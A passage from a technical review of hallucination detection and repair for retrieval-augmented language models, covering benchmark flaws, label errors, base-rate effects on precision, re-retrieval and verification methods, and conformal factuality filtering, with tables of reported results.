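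Most of the detectors in the previous sections have had only a partial check of this kind. Rathmayr and colleagues found that their Grounding Probes lost little accuracy when they compared answers of similar length. This rules out length as the main explanation for the probes' accuracy, but not other features of style. For ReDeEP, the closest check came from Dubanowska's team, who scored RAGTruth's tasks separately and found that much of the detector's apparent success disappeared.

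Some detectors already include part of the control. Bouke's gap compares a sentence's probability with and without the source, so it would be zero for every sentence if the source were absent from both runs. *LUMINA*'s source score would also be zero, but its memory score could still respond to features of the answer alone.

Lookback Lens can't run on the answer alone because its ratios require a source. One could instead replace the source with an unrelated document and see whether the detector still separates the same faulty answers from the sound ones. If it did, it would be relying on something other than the match between answer and source.

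A better-designed dataset can prevent the shortcut. *MiniCheck* trains its model on pairs of nearly identical documents, only one of which supports a given claim. The same claim appears with both labels, so the model can't infer the label from the claim's wording. Yu, Xing and Han's tests of *LatentAudit* have a similar advantage, because they create errors by changing the source and leaving the answer unchanged.

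*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies a related control to detectors that judge long chains of reasoning. It either replaces the final answer with the correct one or deletes the steps that announce the answer, and leaves the rest of the reasoning unchanged. Several detectors' scores shifted considerably, so those scores depended more on the answer than on the reasoning. The scores from the paper's own detector, TRACT, were mostly stable because it removes the steps that announce the answer before calculating anything.

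### Planted errors and natural ones

Benchmarks with naturally occurring errors are harder. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 benchmarks against seven criteria: natural errors, human-checked test labels, long sources, training labels with realistic mistakes, both contradictions and unsupported additions, several models, and several subject areas. None met all seven.

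They built a new benchmark, TRIVIA+, and ran the same detectors on it and on older sets. These are the F1 scores for a version of Mistral-7B trained on each set's labels and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an untrained judge:

| Benchmark | Errors | Trained Mistral-7B | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written on request | 0.996 | 0.825 |
| RAGTruth, questions only | Natural | 0.671 | 0.617 |
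| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.663 | 0.694 |

The lower share of errors in TRIVIA+ explains almost none of the trained detector's drop in F1 from HaluEval. F1 tends to fall when errors are rarer, and they make up 35% of TRIVIA+ compared with half of HaluEval. But if the detector kept its recall and false-alarm rate from HaluEval, its F1 would still be above 0.99 with 35% of the answers faulty. Training helped greatly with artificial errors, apparently because they are easy to recognise, but gave no advantage over the judge on TRIVIA+.

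Developers have good reasons to plant errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to label. Developers know exactly where a planted error is, and they can keep making new examples so that models do not learn the test. But exact labels don't help much if detectors can find the planted errors by their style.

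TRIVIA+ shows how expensive human labeling is. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were still right only about 77% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels for each sentence. To avoid paying people to read mostly sound answers, they chose questions where a commercial model's answer shared few words with the official one. The 35% error rate partly reflects that choice, so it does not estimate how often models err in ordinary use.

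The review's criteria also give little weight to the age of a benchmark's models. RAGTruth gets credit for including several models, though all six date from 2023, and it fails only the criterion on mistakes in training labels. TRIVIA+ uses Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model from 2024, so it also provides little evidence about current models. RAGTruth is difficult to replace. *CORTEX* (2026), a study of word-by-word detection, describes it as the only public RAG benchmark with human labels detailed enough for that purpose.

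### Mistakes in the labels

Those human labels are incomplete. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when annotators rechecked 408 of RAGTruth's answers, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then revised the labels for 2,675 answers and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as before. Some of the increase may come from a stricter standard, since the boundary between a fair inference and an unsupported one is partly a convention.

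On the revised labels, existing detectors missed far more than their published scores suggest. LettuceDetect found 55% of the faulty answers in the larger set and 23% in the smaller one, although over 90% of its flags were correct in both. It was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, so it may have learned to miss the kinds of errors that the first annotators missed.

Yu and colleagues' own detector uses a language model to check each claim, first against parts of the source and then against all of it. It found 92% of the faulty answers in the larger set, with a precision of 78%. This comparison probably favours their method because they also used a language model to choose which labels to review, so errors that such models can detect are more likely to be in the revised set.

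Many evaluations use a program instead of people to label which answers are wrong, and the results can be misleading. Chen and colleagues labelled TRIVIA+ with a language-model judge, whose labels were right about 75% of the time, and used those labels to score their detectors. A judge prompt with a few examples had an F1 of 0.929 on these labels, compared with 0.692 on the human-checked labels. Similar judges make similar mistakes, so when one is scored against another's labels, their shared mistakes count as correct answers.

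Tests of uncertainty methods have often relied on a cruder label based on ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Researchers count the answer as wrong if the overlap is low. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with a language-model judge on questions without sources. For Mistral-7B on one set of questions, the AUROC of a detector based on token probability fell from 0.852 to 0.584 when the judge supplied the labels. This is a drop of 31% from the original score. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower score.

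The judge agreed with people much better than ROUGE did on 200 answers, though the researchers chose many of them because the judge and ROUGE disagreed. ROUGE's bias against long answers is clearer. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE threshold whether or not they were correct, so any detector that tracks length would score well. Repeating an answer's sentences, without changing any facts, raised one AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96.

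Length remained a strong competitor even with the judge's labels. These AUROC values are averages over three sets of questions:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore, which compares internal states across samples | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Semantic entropy did better than length for both models, but for Mistral-7B its lead over averaging the lengths was only about 0.02. Longer answers may really contain more errors, which would make length a legitimate warning sign, but length can't show a reader which claim to check.

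Another difficulty is deciding whether a label should mean that an answer is true or that its source supports it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic labels with human judgments of the factual correctness of 900 answers. Many automatic methods wrongly rejected correct answers that added a true detail missing from the short reference. Most automatic judges made this error less often when asked whether an answer was factually correct instead of whether the reference supported it. For source-grounded answers, labeling factual correctness would cause the opposite error, because it would accept true additions that the source doesn't support.

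Scores for marking the exact words at fault also depend on the unit that annotators marked and the formula used. In an example from *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), these choices change the score of a single prediction from 0.27 to as much as 1.00. Belikova and Rykov also scored individual human annotators against the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.65 when partial overlap counted and 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly. A detector with a low exact-match score may therefore be doing about as well as a person.

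### New documents and new models

Detectors also score lower on new data. Chen and colleagues ran ReDeEP with two Llama 2 models, and its F1 dropped from 0.630 and 0.612 on RAGTruth to 0.535 and 0.531 on TRIVIA+. Because 35% of the TRIVIA+ answers were faulty, flagging every answer would score 0.519, only slightly below ReDeEP's scores. ReDeEP also could not process 14% to 22% of the answers because their sources were too long.

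Every detector in the study had difficulty with long sources. For sources under 1,000 characters, the untrained judge had an F1 of 0.712 and the trained Mistral model 0.725. Above 5,000 characters, their scores fell to 0.621 and 0.504. Five thousand characters is two or three pages, much less than many RAG systems put in a prompt. Part of the drop could be due to a different share of faulty answers among the long examples.

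Probes seem to generalize especially poorly beyond their training data. Rathmayr and colleagues mention that earlier classifiers from the researchers who built HalluRAG fell sharply in accuracy on other datasets. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's experiments, DRIFT scored 0.80 when they trained and tested it on HaluBench, a set of freely written answers, but the same probe scored 0.56 on HaluEval and 0.52 on RAGTruth.

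They claim that all 22 detectors were close to guessing on RAGTruth, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, but their own table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. The result is also weak evidence against the probes because they used only 500 answers, a fifth of them for testing. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on about 15,000 answers and reached 0.89. The label-free methods were at a different disadvantage, because they had to rely on how Llama-3.3-70B processed answers that other models wrote.

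A change in the kind of error can affect a detector as much as a change of dataset. *Beyond Binary Detection* used a language model to write nine kinds of false answer about financial filings. One detector was 80.2% accurate overall but missed between 5.3% and 46.8% of the errors, depending on the kind. It caught small edits more reliably than extensive rewrites. A new generator that makes a different mix of mistakes could therefore lower a detector's recall even if the documents stay the same.

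### When errors become rare

Even a detector that transfers perfectly will raise more false alarms per real error as models improve. Its precision depends on the base rate:

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the detector flags. Suppose that a detector catches 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. For every 1,000 answers, the results would be:

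| Share of answers that are faulty | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, as in TRIVIA+ | 280 | 70 | 65 | 81% |
| 9.3%, GPT-4's rate on RAGTruth's held-out inputs | 74 | 19 | 91 | 45% |
| 2%, a hypothetical better model | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |

The detector has the same error rates in all three rows, but about four in five of its flags are justified in the first row and only about one in seven in the last. Keeping precision at 81% with a base rate of 2% would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to less than 0.4% without missing more errors.

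The same thing happens within a single benchmark. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports error rates on RAGTruth's questions of 4.4% for GPT-4 and 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. With the detector above, 27% of the flags on GPT-4's answers would be correct, compared with 89% on Llama-2-7B's. This helps explain why Grounding Probes had a much lower F1 on the models that made few errors.

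Recall may not stay at 80% in practice either. Better models presumably stop making obvious mistakes first, which leaves the subtle and confident ones. The uncertainty detectors that Kim and colleagues tested missed half of the wrong answers that models kept giving even when given the option to answer "I don't know".

Testing also takes more work as errors become rarer. To collect 100 natural errors, annotators have to read about 290 answers if 35% are faulty and 5,000 if 2% are. Benchmark builders will be increasingly tempted to plant errors or select unusually hard questions, which would make their scores a poorer guide to ordinary use. A developer could avoid some of this by labelling a random sample of a system's answers, which at least gives the base rate of errors and the detector's false-alarm rate for that system.

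Some developers reply that precision is the wrong concern. Yu and colleagues argue that in an audit, missing an error can be much worse than flagging a sound passage. By that standard, the detector in the last row is still useful. A reviewer would read only the 114 flagged answers out of 1,000 and find 16 of the 20 errors, and fewer than 0.5% of the unread answers would be faulty.

Precision may also be higher than measured because the labels are incomplete. When GPT-5 examined a sample of *LUMINA*'s false alarms, it attributed 32% of them to mistakes in RAGTruth's labels. If the same share applied to the 9.3% row, about 63% of the detector's flags would be correct instead of 45%.

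The harm from the remaining false alarms depends on how the flags are used. If a sound sentence is only highlighted, a careful reader loses a few seconds checking it. But a system that automatically rewrites or withholds flagged text would, at the rates in the last row, interfere with six sound answers for every faulty one.

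## Whether acting on a detected error improves the answer

A warning alone leaves the error in the answer. To remove it, a system can search for more evidence and rewrite the sentence before going on, question the model about each claim separately, edit the finished answer, or withhold some or all of it. Every option also affects correct text that the detector flagged by mistake, and these false alarms can outnumber real errors when errors are rare. Context-aware decoding, AARF and early stopping also act while the model is writing, but they change the model's calculations or cut the text short without checking individual claims.

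The best option depends on what went wrong. In the ultrasound example, the passage already states which weeks give the best pictures, so another search would add nothing useful. If the passages don't contain the answer, another search may be the only way to find it.

### Searching again while writing

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, an early method that uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to search. It writes one sentence at a time in a loop:

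1. The model drafts the next sentence without any retrieved documents.
2. The software compares the probability of each token in the draft with a threshold between 0 and 1.
3. If every token reaches the threshold, the draft becomes part of the answer.
4. If any token falls short, the software turns the draft into a search query, and the model writes the sentence again with the new documents in its prompt.

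The system never searches at a threshold of 0 and searches for every sentence at a threshold of 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", giving "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.3, which triggers a search. Searching for the whole draft might find pages about the wrong university, so FLARE removes the doubtful words from the query or has a model turn them into a question, such as which university Biden attended. With the right page in the prompt, the model can correct the name to Delaware.

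In the first tests, GPT-3.5 with FLARE correctly answered 51.0% of questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, compared with 39.4% with a single search at the start and 28.2% without searching. Searching for 40% to 80% of sentences usually worked well, but on a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell when the system searched for more than half of the sentences, apparently because unnecessary documents distracted the model. FLARE did not significantly improve short conversational replies or in-depth answers to open-ended questions.

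Later tests with other models were less favourable. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested FLARE against several successors and its own method. The table shows the percentage of 2WikiMultihopQA questions that each model got right. Moskvoretskii's team accepted any answer that contained the right one, while the other two teams required an exact match.

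| Model | No search | One search | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (Jiang and colleagues) | 28.2 | 39.4 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) | 31.8 | 37.4 | 42.4 |
| OLMo-2-32B (Min and colleagues) | 33.3 | 37.4 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Min and colleagues) | 26.4 | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4.1 (Min and colleagues) | 54.7 | 60.0 | 49.8 |

Moskvoretskii's team found that FLARE beat a single search on only two of six question sets. In Min's tests of three OLMo-2 models on two question sets, FLARE did worse than a single search every time.

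A much simpler rule often works about as well. The model first answers without searching, and the system searches once if the model's measured uncertainty is high. This takes at most one search and two model calls per question, whereas FLARE averaged between two and five calls. On TriviaQA, where the model could answer many questions without searching, one such rule searched for only 22% of the questions and got 65.0% right, compared with 61.0% when the system searched every time. Methods that search repeatedly still did better on multi-step questions, since the first search may reveal what to look for next.

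FLARE's successors mostly changed the signal that triggers a search. DRAGIN combines entropy with attention, and SeaKR uses the model's internal states. Rowen checks whether answers to the same question agree between English and Chinese or between different models. Its most elaborate version made between 53 and 80 model calls per question. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) shows that DRAGIN sometimes writes several wrong words before it searches, or never searches. The paper's method, ETC, tries to search sooner by tracking how entropy changes from one token to the next. In Min's tests, ETC did better than DRAGIN on all three OLMo-2 models but beat a single search in only two of the six comparisons. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that rewriting also makes the user wait.

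Like other uncertainty measures, these signals often miss confident errors. In one of Min's examples, DRAGIN registered little uncertainty when the model named the wrong film director, but a lot at "II", which the model was only repeating from the question. Min's method, QuCo-RAG, instead searches a training collection of about 4 trillion tokens for the two names that a sentence connects. If they never occur near each other, the system retrieves documents and rewrites the sentence. With OLMo-2-13B, QuCo-RAG reached 41.7% accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 29.7% for the next-best method.

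These methods are better at supplying missing facts than at correcting grounding errors. FLARE drafts each sentence without documents and keeps it if the model is confident, so a sentence in the final answer may never have been compared with a source. QuCo-RAG would probably miss the ultrasound error too, because many pages presumably mention both ultrasounds and the 20th week of pregnancy.

### Checking claims without the draft

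*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model drafts an answer, generates questions to check the draft's claims, answers them, and then revises the draft. For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked where each was born, it correctly answered Chicago and Boston, so the revised list could leave them out.

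As in the snowballing experiments, the models were often more accurate when answering a separate question than when writing the draft. When Meta's Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, about 17% of the names were right, but the model correctly answered about 70% of the follow-up questions about individual names.

In the simplest version of Chain-of-Verification, the model writes and answers verification questions in one prompt that also contains the draft. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a new prompt without the draft, so it can't copy the draft's wrong claims.

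Hiding the draft during checking, as the factored version does, gave better results than leaving it visible on every task where the researchers compared the two. For biographies, the share of correct facts was 55.9% without checking, 60.8% with the draft visible and 63.7% with the draft hidden. The share rose to 71.4% when the model also explicitly compared each new answer with the draft before revising it, a larger gain than from hiding the draft.

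The biographies also became shorter, from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3 in the most accurate version. Multiplying these averages by the accuracy figures suggests that the number of wrong facts fell by about half, from 7.3 to 3.5, while the number of correct facts fell only from 9.3 to 8.8. The method lost a larger share of correct answers on lists of people by profession and city. The version that answered all the questions together without the draft cut the wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but also the correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

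The wording of the questions also matters. On another list task, 22% of the names in the final list were right with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. In the researchers' examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggested.

All of these tests relied on the model's memory. With a source, the model could instead answer each question from the documents. A question about the ultrasound passage might ask which weeks give the best pictures, without mentioning 20 to 32. This should help if the mistake came from words the model had already written, but not if the model misreads the passage every time.

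### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) also checks claims one at a time, but against a source. A detector based on Llama-2-13B flagged 916 of the 2,700 answers in RAGTruth's test set. According to the human labels, 740 of the flagged answers were faulty and 176 were clean. The detector missed another 203 faulty answers, so the system never repaired them.

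A program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. Another model, Qwen-2.5-32B, served as the verifier. It received each claim with the source and had to say whether the source supported it:

support = probability of "Yes" / (probability of "Yes" + probability of "No")

The system kept claims that scored at least 0.5 and sent the other 3,014 for repair. The researchers compared three repairs:

- *Deletion* removes the claim.
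- *Source substitution* replaces the claim with the fragment of the source that shares the most words with it. If the replacement fails a check, the system deletes the claim.
- *Rewriting* has a smaller Qwen model correct the claim. If the new version fails the check, the system tries source substitution and then deletion.

The check looks for names, numbers and dates that are not in the source, and the verifier then scores the new text.

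One answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible sentence but not the arrest date. Deletion removed the correct part of the claim along with the date. Source substitution produced "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison", both of which are clearly better than deletion here.

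Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained an unsupported statement. The last three columns of the table show how many percentage points the share of faulty answers fell compared with the unedited versions. Replaced and rewritten claims count as kept.

| Repair | Claims kept | Text kept | Fall, Qwen-2.5-32B | Fall, Llama-3.1-70B | Fall, Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
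| Deletion | 62.0% | 64.3% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Source substitution | 71.6% | about 75% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 80.1% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

Deletion reduced judged errors the most, followed by source substitution and then rewriting. This order was the same for all three judges, although the difference between source substitution and rewriting was not statistically significant for Llama. Deletion also kept the least text and rewriting the most. Even the rewriting system deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims sent for repair, while it rewrote 913 and replaced 459 with source text.

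The sizes of these effects are very uncertain because the judges' ratings differed so much. Qwen marked 65.2% of the rewritten answers as faulty, and Gemma marked 97.7%. Before any repair, the judges flagged errors in 74% to 98% of the answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean. Qwen-2.5-32B was also the verifier, so the system had already removed or changed the claims that this model flagged. That may be why the scores it gave improved the most.

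Deletion could also look good simply because shorter answers contain fewer claims for a judge to reject, and the study has no control that deletes the same number of claims at random. The human labels offer a better test for the 6,921 claims that the researchers could match to them. The verifier flagged 1,035 of the 1,206 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported (a recall of 86%) and 1,549 of the 5,715 others (27%). Deleting the flagged claims is therefore much better than deleting claims at random.

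Still, it removed three sound claims for every two bad ones, because the verifier's precision was only 0.401. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raised precision only to 0.464 and reduced recall to 0.789.

The detector wrongly flagged 176 of the clean answers in the test set and correctly left the other 1,581 alone. The system edited 83.5% of the wrongly flagged answers, which is about 147, or 8% of all the clean answers. On average, the wrongly flagged answers kept 74.6% of their text after deletion and 90.0% after rewriting. Some of the edits may have removed errors that the annotators had missed.

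Keeping more text does not necessarily make an answer better. In one restaurant description, source substitution replaced a claim about the ambiance with a complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The complaint is grounded, but it does not describe the ambiance. Mulakkayala and colleagues still count it as kept content. They did not test which versions readers find more useful, so their results cannot show which repair is best.

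### Filtering claims to a chosen error rate

The repair study used a fixed threshold of 0.5, from which a user cannot tell how many errors will remain. Conformal filtering instead sets the threshold to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced this use of conformal prediction, a general statistical method for attaching guarantees to a model's output.

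The method needs a calibration set of answers in which someone has labelled every claim as supported or unsupported. A scoring program gives each claim a number, with higher numbers for claims that seem better supported. The next step is to record the highest score of any unsupported claim in each answer. A filter has to remove every claim with that score or lower to leave only supported claims.

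Suppose that there are nine calibration answers. Two have no unsupported claims, so they need no filtering. For the other seven, the highest scores of unsupported claims are:

0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.62, 0.80

With the two clean answers at the front, 0.62 is eighth in the list and 0.80 is ninth. The threshold is the value at this position, where *n* is the number of calibration answers and α is the acceptable error rate:

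position = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

If one answer in five may contain an error, α is 0.2 and the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.62. The system deletes every claim that scores 0.62 or less. Suppose that a new answer about ultrasounds has three claims:

- Drinking water beforehand is advisable (score 0.96).
- The scan takes half an hour (score 0.55).
- The best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks (score 0.10).

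Only the advice about water remains. The filter removed the error, but it also removed the claim about the scan's length, which the source may support.

The guarantee depends on how the new answer ranks against the nine calibration answers. Its value is the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim, if it has one. If the new answer is like the other nine, its value is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ordered from lowest to highest. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth calibration value, in which case the filter removes every unsupported claim.

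A stricter guarantee requires more calibration data. With nine calibration answers, an error rate of 10% gives position 9 and raises the threshold to 0.80. An error rate of 5% gives position 10, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to delete everything. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration answers.

### When new cases differ from the calibration set

The argument works only if the new answer could have been any member of the calibration set, an assumption that statisticians call exchangeability. This assumption can fail if users ask different questions or a developer changes the model. Even when it holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over many answers, so some kinds of question may have a higher error rate than others.

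Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. They gave models documents that were sufficient to answer each question, so poor retrieval could not cause the errors. When they calibrated the filter on GPT-4's claims and used it on smaller open models' answers, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially for mathematics problems.

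They also replaced some of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the results fell below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. A developer would also have to know roughly how many false claims to expect, because adding too few did not restore the guarantee.

Some systems apply conformal prediction to retrieval instead, keeping only passages that are likely to come from the right document. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* and improved answer quality by up to 6% on some datasets. They warn that conformal prediction's guarantee does not hold in general, because it requires exchangeability, which depends on how the search program is set up.

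### What the guarantee costs

In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, where GPT-4 wrote biographies without sources, filtering raised the share with no false claims from about 25% to 80% and kept around half of the claims. In recent tests with retrieved sources, the loss of claims grew quickly as the accuracy target became stricter.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Llama-3.1-8B in a system where the model could search up to three times before answering. They used 60 questions from each of three sets and repeatedly split them into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. Combining their percentages gives these approximate results for GPT-6 Luna on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries:

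| Target for error-free answers | Only supported claims left | At least one unsupported claim left | Nothing left | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65 | 35 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 62 | 17 | 21 | 63% |
| 90% | 43 | 8 | 49 | 36% |
| 95% | 15 | 2 | 83 | 11% |

The 80% target looks like a reasonable tradeoff. It halves the number of answers with unsupported claims, and almost as many questions as before get a fully supported answer, though the answers are shorter. At 95%, the system withholds the whole answer to most questions. An empty answer counts as a success under the guarantee because it contains no errors, so the success rate is about 98% even though only 15 of the 100 questions get a fully supported answer.

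The amount of content removed varies with the questions. With the 95% target on TriviaQA, about 49 out of 100 GPT-6 Luna answers were fully supported, two contained an unsupported claim and 49 were empty. Across both models and all three question sets, the 95% target kept between 11% and 43% of the claims.

These figures are rough. With only 30 calibration answers, the threshold for the 95% target is the highest value among them, so one unsupported claim with a very high score can determine how much the system deletes. Each model also labelled its own claims as supported or unsupported, and the guarantee depends on those labels being accurate.

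Answers can be poor even when the success rate is high. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, an earlier study of a system that always follows a fixed search procedure, Rehman and Yeh (2026) found that GPT-4o mini had a 96.4% success rate on Natural Questions at the 95% target. But only 9.7% of its answers had any content left, and 28% of those still contained an unsupported claim. Raising the target from 85% to 95% did not make the remaining answers more reliable.

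The scoring method is probably part of the problem. Both studies use a small model's embeddings to measure how similar each passage is to the claim and to the search query, then multiply the two similarities and keep the highest result. This gives high scores to on-topic claims, whether or not the source supports them. A claim with the wrong range, such as "The best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks", would score about the same as one with the correct range.

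A score that measures support directly could remove fewer sound claims. Chen and colleagues found that a small entailment model did at least as well as large language models that rated each claim, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But every scoring method they tried removed many true claims at strict targets. Deleting a claim can also break an argument if a later step depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

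Conformal filtering can set the right threshold for a given score, but it cannot make a poor score informative. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which applies conformal methods to retrieved evidence, also warns that a stricter threshold alone cannot compensate for an unreliable scorer.
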